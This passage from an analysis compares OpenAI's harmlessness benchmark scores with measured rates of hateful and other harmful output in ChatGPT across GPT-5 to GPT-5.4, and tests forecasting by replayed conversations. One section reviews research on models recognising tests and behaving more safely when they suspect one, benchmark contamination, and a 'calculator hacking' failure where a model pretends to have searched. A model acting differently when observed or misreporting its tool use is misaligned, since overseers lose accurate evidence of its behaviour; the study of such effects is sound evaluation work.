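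For the production rates, Williams and colleagues sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the four models:

| Model | Period sampled | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

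The conversations come from the limited ChatGPT traffic described earlier, which excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation, using separate instructions for each category.

### Hate and harassment

The two categories closest to toxic output gave these results, with production rates per 100,000 turns:

| Model | Hate: benchmark failure rate | Hate: production rate | Harassment: benchmark failure rate | Harassment: production rate |
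|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 24.1% | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 29.4% | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 19.0% | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 21.0% | 63.4 |

For both hate and harassment, the failure rate and the production rate rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. The failure rate therefore matched the direction of all six changes in the production rate, which would happen by chance one time in 64. But hate and harassment rose and fell together, so there may be only three independent results, and three matches out of three would happen by chance one time in eight. The last rise in harassment, from 56.0 to 63.4, is also small enough to be sampling error.

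Benchmark scores agreed with production rates much less often when the models compared did not directly follow each other. There are six such comparisons, three for each category, and scores and rates agreed in only one (harassment from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4). From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, hate failures on the benchmark fell by 82%, while hateful output in ChatGPT rose by 56%.

Over the whole series, the benchmark failure rate for hate halved, while the production rate for hate rose 3.4 times. Combined output of hate and harassment rose from about 43 to 102 per 100,000 turns, while their average failure rate fell from 17.9% to 13.4%.

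Much of this disagreement comes from GPT-5, which had the second-highest benchmark failure rate in both categories but the lowest production rate in both. For harassment, the benchmark ranked the other three models in the same order as their production rates. For hate, the two measures still differed, because GPT-5.1 failed the benchmark nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4 but had almost the same production rate.

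GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so it may have missed abuse in its own replies. But it gave GPT-5 the highest rates of the four models for both violent and non-violent wrongdoing, so it wasn't lenient towards itself in every category.

### Converting a failure rate into a production rate

Dividing each failure rate by the matching production rate shows how many times too high the benchmark was for each model:

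| Model | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,026 | 753 |
| GPT-5.1 | 418 | 418 |
| GPT-5.2 | 118 | 339 |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 331 |

The ratio of the benchmark failure rate to the production rate varied almost ninefold for hate. For harassment it was much steadier after GPT-5, and dividing each of the last three failure rates by 360 would give the production rate to within about 16%. But 360 could only have been chosen after seeing the production rates. Dividing GPT-5.1's failure rate by GPT-5's ratio would have predicted 39 harassing turns per 100,000, when the measured rate was 70.4.

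Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible conversion. For each category, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the two rates:

log q = α · log x + β

Here x is the benchmark failure rate and q is the production rate. If α is 1, the two rates are always in the same proportion, and if α is 0, the failure rate gives no information about the production rate. The researchers fitted α and β to data from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's benchmark results to estimate its production rates.

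For hate, the published figures give an α of about 0.16, so a benchmark failure rate ten times as high would correspond to a production rate only about 1.4 times as high. For violent wrongdoing, α is about −0.6, so models with more benchmark failures had fewer failures in production.

An estimate made this way is useful only if it beats the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will have the same production rate as the last one. The table compares the two, per 100,000 turns:

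| Category | Estimate from benchmark | GPT-5.2's production rate | GPT-5.4's production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
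| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

(GPT-5.2's rates include a small statistical adjustment, so a few differ by 0.1 from those given elsewhere.)

The benchmark estimates were within roughly a factor of two of the production rates for seven of the nine categories. They were too low by a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and 46 for extremism. GPT-5.4 had failed none of the benchmark's prompts in either category, so the formula predicted almost no failures in production.

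Assuming that GPT-5.4's production rates would match GPT-5.2's gave more accurate predictions than the benchmark scores in five categories, including harassment, and was off by a factor of about five at worst. For hate, the two methods were almost equally wrong. GPT-5.4's benchmark scores would therefore have been of little help to someone who already knew GPT-5.2's production rates.

This was a weak test of the conversion because a line fitted to three points is unreliable. A longer series of models might give a better formula. Williams and colleagues found a mistake in their original calculation after seeing the results, and correcting it made the benchmark look better, so the estimates are at least fair to the benchmark.

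### Other kinds of harmful content

Hate and harassment were among the benchmark's best categories. The next table gives the other seven, with the four models in order of release:

| Category | Benchmark failure rate (%) | Production rate (per 100,000 turns) | Correct directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9 → 8.7 → 0.9 → 3.4 | 2.4 → 9.4 → 7.2 → 12.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Violence | 9.1 → 14.5 → 9.1 → 16.9 | 7.7 → 11.3 → 11.4 → 13.7 | 2 of 3 |
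| Self-harm | 5.1 → 7.2 → 4.7 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 5.5 → 5.0 → 3.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 → 16.3 → 7.7 → 0.0 | 31.0 → 23.6 → 13.2 → 11.4 | 2 of 3 |
| Sexual content | 5.4 → 6.6 → 3.9 → 6.7 | 69.4 → 53.0 → 88.7 → 110.2 | 1 of 3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8 → 4.1 → 2.1 → 2.9 | 35.2 → 19.7 → 24.9 → 15.9 | 0 of 3 |
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 2.0 → 0.8 → 4.6 | 0 of 3 |

The "violence" category means graphic depictions of injury, while the two "wrongdoing" categories mean helping with illegal or violent acts.

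Across all nine categories, the benchmark got the direction right in 16 of 27 comparisons, or 59%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 22% of the time, and always predicting a rise would have got 14 right. The count treats the three extremism comparisons as errors because the scores didn't change. Without them, the benchmark got 16 of 24 right, which guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time. The 22% and 8% figures assume that the categories move independently, which they clearly don't.

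In all eight benchmark categories other than extremism, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 then did better than GPT-5.1. But when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, five of the nine production rates rose and four fell. The benchmark may have measured how a model handles difficult conversations in general, which may have been only loosely related to how often each kind of content appeared in ordinary conversations.

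The benchmark was no better at predicting the direction of large changes in the production rate than of small ones, even though small changes may only be noise. It got 7 of 13 directions right where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and 9 of 14 where it changed by less. The forecasting method that the study was designed to test, which replays real conversations with the new model, got 12 of the same 13 large changes right. Extremism accounts for part of the benchmark's weak result, because all three of its changes were large and the benchmark got all three wrong. Without them, it would have got 7 of 10 large changes right.

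Extremism is the clearest case of a saturated test. All four models had perfect scores while the production rate went from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns. The test may also have been very small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists extremism scores of 92.5%, 96.2% and 98.1% for later models, which match 4, 2 and 1 failures in 53 conversations. If the test had 53 conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.5% on similar conversations.

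The production figures for extremism are also based on few cases. At 0.8 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about two. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 is harder to explain, because a single flagged reply in a sample that size would give 0.5. Williams and colleagues may have graded more replies than the listed number of conversations suggests, which would make the sampling errors smaller.

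The benchmark was somewhat better at showing which kinds of failure were more common within one model. Across the nine categories, the rank correlation between benchmark failure rate and production rate ranged from about 0.4 for GPT-5.2 to about 0.8 for GPT-5.4. Harassment was more common than hate in production for every model, which matched the benchmark. But sexual content was the most common failure in production for three of the four models and never ranked above third on the benchmark.

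### Revised scores

The six correct directions for hate and harassment depend on which edition of the benchmark results one uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives new Challenging Prompts scores for the older models. The harassment figures are unchanged, but two of the three hate figures are not:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate failures, GPT-5.4 card | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
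| Hate failures, GPT-5.5 card | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| Hate in production, per 100,000 turns | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

In the later figures, hate failures fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the production rate more than doubled. With those figures, the benchmark would have got five of the six directions right instead of all six. It would also lose a correct direction for sexual content involving minors between the same two models, but gain one for non-violent wrongdoing between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, if GPT-5 keeps its old score (the April card gives no new one). Over all nine categories, the number of correct directions would drop from 16 to 15 out of 27. For large changes, it would drop from 7 to 5 out of 13.

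OpenAI says that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and that results vary somewhat between runs. But some of the revisions seem too large for that to explain. GPT-5.1's failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing was revised from 16.3% to 1.0%, so the test or its grader probably changed. The earlier figures may still be the better ones to compare with the production data, because the version of GPT-5.2 that people used in December and January may not be the one OpenAI tested in April.

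A model's hate score can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate prompts in April, more than twice as many as GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the failures came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The translations are still toxic output in the sense that the text is abusive, but they aren't misconduct by the model.

The production rates for hate could also include permitted translations of hateful text, since the short definition of hate that Williams and colleagues give makes no exception for translation. If the grader flagged faithful translations, part of the difference between models could come from how often people used them to translate. The published rates don't separate translation from other tasks.

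By July, GPT-5.5's hate failure rate had fallen from 13.2% to zero. OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment tests because the two overlapped. The merged test should have changed the older models' results too, since they had failed between 19% and 29% of the harassment prompts. But the July scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to their April scores for hate alone, so OpenAI probably copied them from the old test. The hate failure rates in the July table, 5.7% for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.5, therefore probably come from different tests.

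### Figures for later models

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also estimate how often harmful content would appear in ordinary use. OpenAI forecast these rates before release rather than measuring them afterwards, so they don't add new pairs of scores and production rates to the comparison.

OpenAI forecast that about 56 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy, compared with 8.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI compared the two models using its July method for both, it found no significant change in harassment. Most of the difference between the forecasts therefore seems to come from the change in method. OpenAI confirms that it changed its procedure so much that GPT-5.5's measured production rates could not fairly be compared with the April forecasts.

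The July forecasts offer a rough check on the benchmark, since they apply one method to both models. They predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, but the Challenging Prompts score for sexual content improved slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%. The only other significant change OpenAI forecast was an improvement in replies to users with mental health problems. It forecast no significant change in gore, the new name for the violence category, but benchmark failures on gore rose from 20.0% to 29.2%. These disagreements are with forecasts, so they are weaker evidence than the measured rates.

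In the commentary *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomes the attention to ordinary traffic and does not mind if people can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice. But thezvi also complains that changes of method make many of the figures impossible to compare with earlier cards. Each change starts a new series with only one or two models in it, which makes it hard to judge whether benchmarks track production rates.

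The September card for GPT-6 Astra includes new Challenging Prompts results, but its section on safe completions gives no production rate or forecast for harmful content in ChatGPT. Its alignment section does include a simulation, but that uses OpenAI's internal coding traffic. OpenAI monitors the same categories after launch, so it probably has the figures needed to extend the comparison.

### How much four models can show

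The four models all belong to one series and give only three steps from one release to the next. The revised hate scores and the small change in harassment suggest that the last step, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, could easily have gone the other way under slightly different conditions. The evidence against a fixed conversion between scores and production rates is much stronger than the evidence for or against their moving in the same direction. One clear exception is enough to rule out a fixed conversion, and sampling error can't explain a ninefold variation for hate.

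Part of the disagreement may also come from changes in what users typed, since the samples cover different periods. GPT-5's sample covers fourteen weeks and begins on the day of its release, when people may have been more inclined to test its limits. GPT-5.4's sample covers two weeks and begins a week after release. Whatever its cause, the disagreement matters to anyone who wants to know how much toxic output users will see.

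OpenAI was studying its own products, and outsiders can't check the production rates because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues also had some reason to want the benchmark to do badly, because it competed with their own forecasting method. But they registered their forecasts and scoring rules for GPT-5.4 before they looked at its production results, and they reported corrections that made their method look worse. They also published all 27 pairs of changes, so anyone can redo the counts.

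The results may not apply to other benchmarks, since one with different prompts might track production rates better or worse. Perspective's definition of toxicity also includes more than hate and harassment.

### Evidence from other companies' models

ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, gives a rough idea of production rates for other companies' products. In it, a larger share of replies was flagged for Grok than for Perplexity. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Grok 4.3 did much worse than GPT-4o on offensive language. Both results suggest that Grok is more prone to toxic output than some of its rivals. But ShareChat dates from 2025 and probably contains replies from earlier versions of Grok, and Grok's users sent more messages that the moderation model flagged.

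An older study, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), introduced Stanford's HELM suite and used it to test 30 models from 12 organisations on ordinary tasks, though without real users. Liang and colleagues argued that researchers should measure toxicity in the contexts where they expect people to use the models, instead of following the usual practice of measuring it only on special prompts such as those in RealToxicityPrompts. They therefore measured seven properties, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, wherever possible on 16 core scenarios, which covered six kinds of task, including question answering and summarising. HELM also had separate tests designed to draw out toxic text.

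On HELM's core scenarios, toxicity was low on average and largely the same for every model. Toxic text was more common in the HELM results that Pozzobon and colleagues later regraded, where about one in ten continuations from two of OpenAI's models was toxic. If models were equally safe on ordinary tasks, a ranking based on provocative prompts would not show which one produced less toxic output in everyday work.

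The HELM result is limited evidence of production rates. In some of the tasks, such as toxicity detection, the model only has to label a text, so it has no opportunity to produce abuse. People also use chatbots for stories, jokes and arguments, which offer far more opportunity for toxic output than reading-comprehension questions. And few of the 30 models were trained to follow instructions the way chat models now are.

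Liang and colleagues' finding that models were about equally toxic on ordinary tasks and OpenAI's figures, in which the production rate for hate more than tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, can both be true. Liang and colleagues were describing averages, which would barely change with differences this small in absolute terms. In 10,000 ordinary replies, one would expect about one hateful reply at GPT-5's rate and about four at GPT-5.4's.

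## Why might a score improve while the production rate does not?

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, hate failures on OpenAI's benchmark halved while hateful output in ChatGPT more than tripled. The choice of benchmark prompts and grader errors can produce such a gap. Developers may also train a model on material that resembles the test. The model may detect that it is being tested and produce less toxic output than usual. Users' requests and the developer's instructions may also change after the test.

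### Training towards the test

Researchers publish many benchmarks online, so the prompts can end up in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. A developer can get a similar effect without copying any prompts, by collecting training examples similar to the ones the model failed. Either way, the score may improve more than the model's behaviour with real users does.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on a benchmark can raise a model's score on reasoning tests. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. On Minerva Math, the contaminated copy scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for a copy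 trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

Harmlessness benchmarks may be easier to train for than reasoning tests, because a refusal is the right answer to nearly every prompt. A model could learn to refuse anything written in the benchmark's style, without memorising individual prompts, and still respond badly to the same request in a user's own words.

A model's score may improve only on the benchmark's existing prompts. One way to look for this is to write new prompts and see whether scores fall. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new English prompts than on the 2024 set, or 0.07 lower excluding the two models whose prompts were all blocked.

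This drop doesn't prove contamination, because the new prompts also differ in style and may be harder. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, before AIR-BENCH 2024 came out, so it can't have been trained on the published benchmark. Its score still fell by 0.09, which is more than the average. Contamination might explain why the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 fell about twice as far, but these models may also be more sensitive to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which also came out after the 2024 benchmark, did slightly better on the new prompts.

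Results for guard models are similarly ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research.

Searching the training data for exact copies of test prompts does not detect subtler training towards the test. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for making models more resistant to attacks, reports a check of the training data used in its experiments, which found that one dataset shared topics with the attack benchmarks but no exact prompts. Such overlap is hard to avoid, since a developer who wants a model to handle hateful requests well has to train it on hateful requests.

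Accidental contamination is less likely for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from users' conversations instead of a public dataset. But OpenAI built the test from its own models' failures, and those are the failures it has the most reason to correct through training. If it did, the score could improve a lot while the models produced hateful output just as often in the many other situations that lead to it.

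It is well established that training on test questions can raise a score. There is much less evidence that this has inflated the harmlessness scores of current chat models, and none of these studies measured how often a model writes toxic text.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could also make a score too favourable. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. A monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning during the task and checked whether it mentioned that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model's work is being overseen. The results for five of the test groups and for real conversations were:

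| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
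| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

None of the tests was a toxicity benchmark, and Williams and colleagues didn't report these measurements for Challenging Prompts. The detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. Hateful messages copied from real chats lack these features, so Challenging Prompts may be much harder to recognise as a test, although a conversation full of provocations might still look suspicious.

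The table also shows that a model able to recognise a test may not mention it during the task. Even in the scheming tests, almost all the mentions came from one dataset, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and several others had none. A rate from one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to another, and these figures can't be applied to tests about hate.

For awareness to distort a harmlessness score, it also has to change how the model responds. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied this with Qwen3-32B and 55 harmful prompts from a benchmark called FORTRESS. They generated 500 replies to each prompt and sorted them by what the model's reasoning said about being tested:

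| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of replies | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |

(The remaining replies mentioned both kinds of test, mentioned a test without specifying the kind, or were too short to grade.)

The refusal rate across all graded replies was 44.7%. If stated awareness caused the whole difference, it added about 10 percentage points to that rate. That is probably more than it would add on a typical benchmark, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose the 55 prompts that made the model mention tests most often. The difference could also arise because more obviously harmful prompts lead the model both to suspect a safety test and to refuse.

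To test cause and effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took replies whose reasoning had not mentioned a test, inserted a sentence about one, and had the model continue. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher when the sentence said the user was testing the model's ability to refuse than when it said the user was testing its ability to follow complex instructions. (One passage in the results gives the opposite direction, but it conflicts with the rest of the paper and is probably a mistake.) The kind of test mentioned in a model's reasoning can therefore affect its answer, but the experiment didn't measure how the model would have behaved if it had treated the request as real.

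In a second experiment, stated awareness mattered little. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the neurons (small internal units) in QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. They then held those neurons at their average level for the rest of the reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

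But refusals also fell on questions where the model had never mentioned a test in the first place. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, the refusal rate on those questions dropped from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues divided the overall fall in refusals into three parts:

- Removing the text about being tested explained 4–10% of the fall, and the margin of error included zero.
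- About half came from the same neurons directly promoting refusal.
- The remaining 39–47% came from unspoken awareness or from other internal changes, which the experiment couldn't separate.

Another possible explanation weakens some of the earlier evidence that awareness of being tested makes models safer. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. It may have been behaving well before because it suspected a test. But if those features also support good behaviour directly, as the neurons in QwQ-32B support refusal, suppressing them would increase misbehaviour even if awareness had no effect.

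Other results are mixed. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. Making a model less aware sometimes led it to comply with a request it had refused, and sometimes made no difference. In other cases, making it more aware led it to carry out a harmful task it had refused before. A model may be less likely to refuse if it treats the scenario as imaginary. Jonnalagadda (2026), in a draft technical report, cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) that added or removed sentences about being tested in open models' reasoning and found only a limited effect on behaviour.

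These experiments mainly measured refusals, compliance or other misbehaviour, not toxic text. A more direct test would give a model the same hateful prompts in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like an ordinary message. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes a way to produce the second version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrites a test prompt in seven natural-sounding ways while keeping its intent, and a classifier that uses a model's internal activity then selects the rewrite that looks most like real use.

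For awareness to explain an improving score, it must also increase from one model to the next or affect the newer model more. If two models recognise a test equally often and respond to it in the same way, both scores are too favourable by a similar amount. Awareness can increase during training. Feng and colleagues compared three training stages of the open model OLMo 3 and found that it mentioned tests much more often after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It is unknown whether anything similar happened between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

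### Changes after release

A benchmark score describes a model on the day of the test, but the production rate can change every week. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor. For the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. The comparison covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but not GPT-5.4, because two weeks of data was too little.

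Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over fourteen weeks, each week contributed about 14,000. At GPT-5's average rate of 11.4 hateful turns per 100,000, a typical week would contain one or two, and one more or fewer would change that week's rate by half or more. Sampling error matters much less for common failures, such as fabricated facts.

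The rest of the variation could come from OpenAI as well as from users, because OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use. If hateful output doubled in a given week, more users might have asked for hateful jokes, or a new instruction might have made the model more likely to write them. The weekly rates would look the same either way. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could publish the dates of its changes, or replay the same conversations with the old and new instructions.

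Either kind of change can make a published score out of date. Suppose a developer tells its chatbot to match the user's tone. Polite users would notice little, but abusive users would start to get abuse in return. If the benchmark ran without that instruction, its score would stay the same.

Instructions can change a model's output, as happened with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the chatbot, not the underlying language model. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A benchmark run on the language model alone would have given the same score before, during and after the incident.

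There is therefore good evidence that production rates change after release, and unlike the evidence on the other two causes, it covers hateful output. It is much less clear how much of the change comes from users and how much from developers.

### The rise in hate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, benchmark failures fell while hateful output in production rose. Training towards the test or growing evaluation awareness could explain the fall, but neither alone would make users see more hateful output. The rise needs another explanation, such as different requests from users, different instructions from OpenAI, or models that behaved worse in ordinary conversations.

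Some of the figures that Williams and colleagues published help to narrow this down. They took real conversations from the period when one model was in use and had that model and its successor each write the next reply. The hateful replies per 100,000 were:

| Conversations from the period of | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.2 | 20.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 37.9 | 27.6 | – |
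| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 14.3 | 25.1 |

Each row compares two models on conversations from the same period, so differences within a row can't come from changes in what users typed. Each column compares one model's replies across periods. GPT-5.1's rate was almost twice as high on conversations from its own period as on those from GPT-5's, and GPT-5.2's was about half as high on conversations from its own period as on those from GPT-5.1's. The conversations therefore seem to matter about as much as the model.

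Multiplying the three changes within rows gives a rough estimate of how much the models themselves changed:

(20.2 / 12.2) × (27.6 / 37.9) × (25.1 / 14.3) ≈ 2.1

By this estimate, GPT-5.4 would produce about twice as much hateful output as GPT-5 in the same conversations. The production rate rose by a factor of 3.4, so the remaining factor of about 1.6 would come from changes in the conversations and differences between the replays and real use. Changes in use could therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

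The estimate is uncertain. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a rate of 14.3 per 100,000 would mean about 29 hateful replies, with a standard error of nearly 20%, and the calculation combines six such rates. It also assumes that the difference between two models would be the same in any period, and Williams and colleagues give no figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on the same conversations. The conversations also include earlier replies by the model then in use. If GPT-5.1 had already joined in with a user's abuse, GPT-5.2 would have been continuing a conversation in which more abuse was likely.

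There is even less evidence about why the benchmark scores improved. OpenAI could have trained the later models on conversations like the Challenging Prompts, the later models could have been better at recognising the test, or they could have improved on difficult prompts while getting worse on ordinary ones. The published data cannot distinguish between these explanations, or show how much of the rise in the production rate came from users and how much from OpenAI's instructions.

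## Can the production rate be forecast before release?

A developer can forecast production rates by replaying real conversations with the new model and grading its replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The method was good at predicting which kinds of failure would become much more or less common, but less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would match GPT-5.2's.

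### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance of selection.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and write grading instructions for any that matter.
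5. Fix all the grading instructions and grade the replies. The share that fails in a category is the forecast for that category.
6. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare the rates.

Deployment simulation uses the mix of prompts that the old model received, while a benchmark uses a mix chosen by its designers. The simulation's forecast should therefore be accurate if users' messages stay much the same and the new model replies in the simulation as it would in ChatGPT.

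The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. If a new model's sharper tone made users angrier, and their anger then led the model to produce more abuse, the forecast would miss the increase. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers predicted whether a failure would become more or less common by comparing the old and new models' rates on the same conversations, in the nine categories that Challenging Prompts also covers. The simulation got the direction of change right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the benchmark. If the categories moved independently, random guessing would do at least as well as the simulation about 1% of the time.

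Nearly all of the simulation's advantage came from large changes. Where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes correctly, missing only a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. Of the 14 smaller changes, it predicted 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would get, and the benchmark predicted 9. For hate and harassment, the simulation predicted 5 of 6 directions correctly and the benchmark predicted all 6.

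Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of the three models), the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of failure are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the measured rates, and using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged as the forecast gives about 0.87.

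The typical error for GPT-5.4 was also about the same, with a median of about a factor of 1.5 both for the simulation and for GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues chose a formal test in advance that scores a forecast by how surprising the measured counts would be if the forecast were right. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Three common failures unrelated to toxic language, such as inventing facts, had the largest effect on that average. The two methods scored almost the same when only the 11 categories of disallowed content are counted.

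The simulation forecast rates more accurately than GPT-5.2's rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. It helps when a rate changes substantially and tends to add error when it doesn't. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so it can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

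The simulation's advantage over the estimates based on Challenging Prompts is also uncertain. In the study's final analysis, the simulation beat those estimates in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, meaning that a result at least this favourable would occur 4.7% of the time if neither method were better. Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they had corrected an error in the benchmark-based estimates after seeing the production data.

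They had also revised the forecasts themselves. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and the second on 20 April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the production data. They finished only the March forecasts before release, and these did not significantly beat either the benchmark (p = 0.13) or GPT-5.2's rates (p = 0.64).

### Hate and harassment in GPT-5.4

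For the two categories closest to toxic output, every method gave too low a figure:

| Per 100,000 turns | Hate | Harassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 25.1 | 36.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2's production rate | 17.9 | 56.0 | 73.9 |
| Estimate from Challenging Prompts | 18.6 | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4's production rate | 39.0 | 63.4 | 102.4 |

The simulation came closest on hate, where it correctly predicted a large rise but underestimated its size. On harassment it did worst of the three, predicting a small fall when the rate rose. Assuming no change would have given the best forecast of the total amount of toxic output.

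The benchmark-based estimates come from the line the researchers fitted to the logarithms of the three earlier models' production rates. For hate and harassment, a developer could have got nearly the same estimates without GPT-5.4's benchmark score, by taking the geometric mean of the three earlier rates. Those means are 19.8 for hate and 50.1 for harassment, and both estimates are within 7% of them.

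### Where the errors come from

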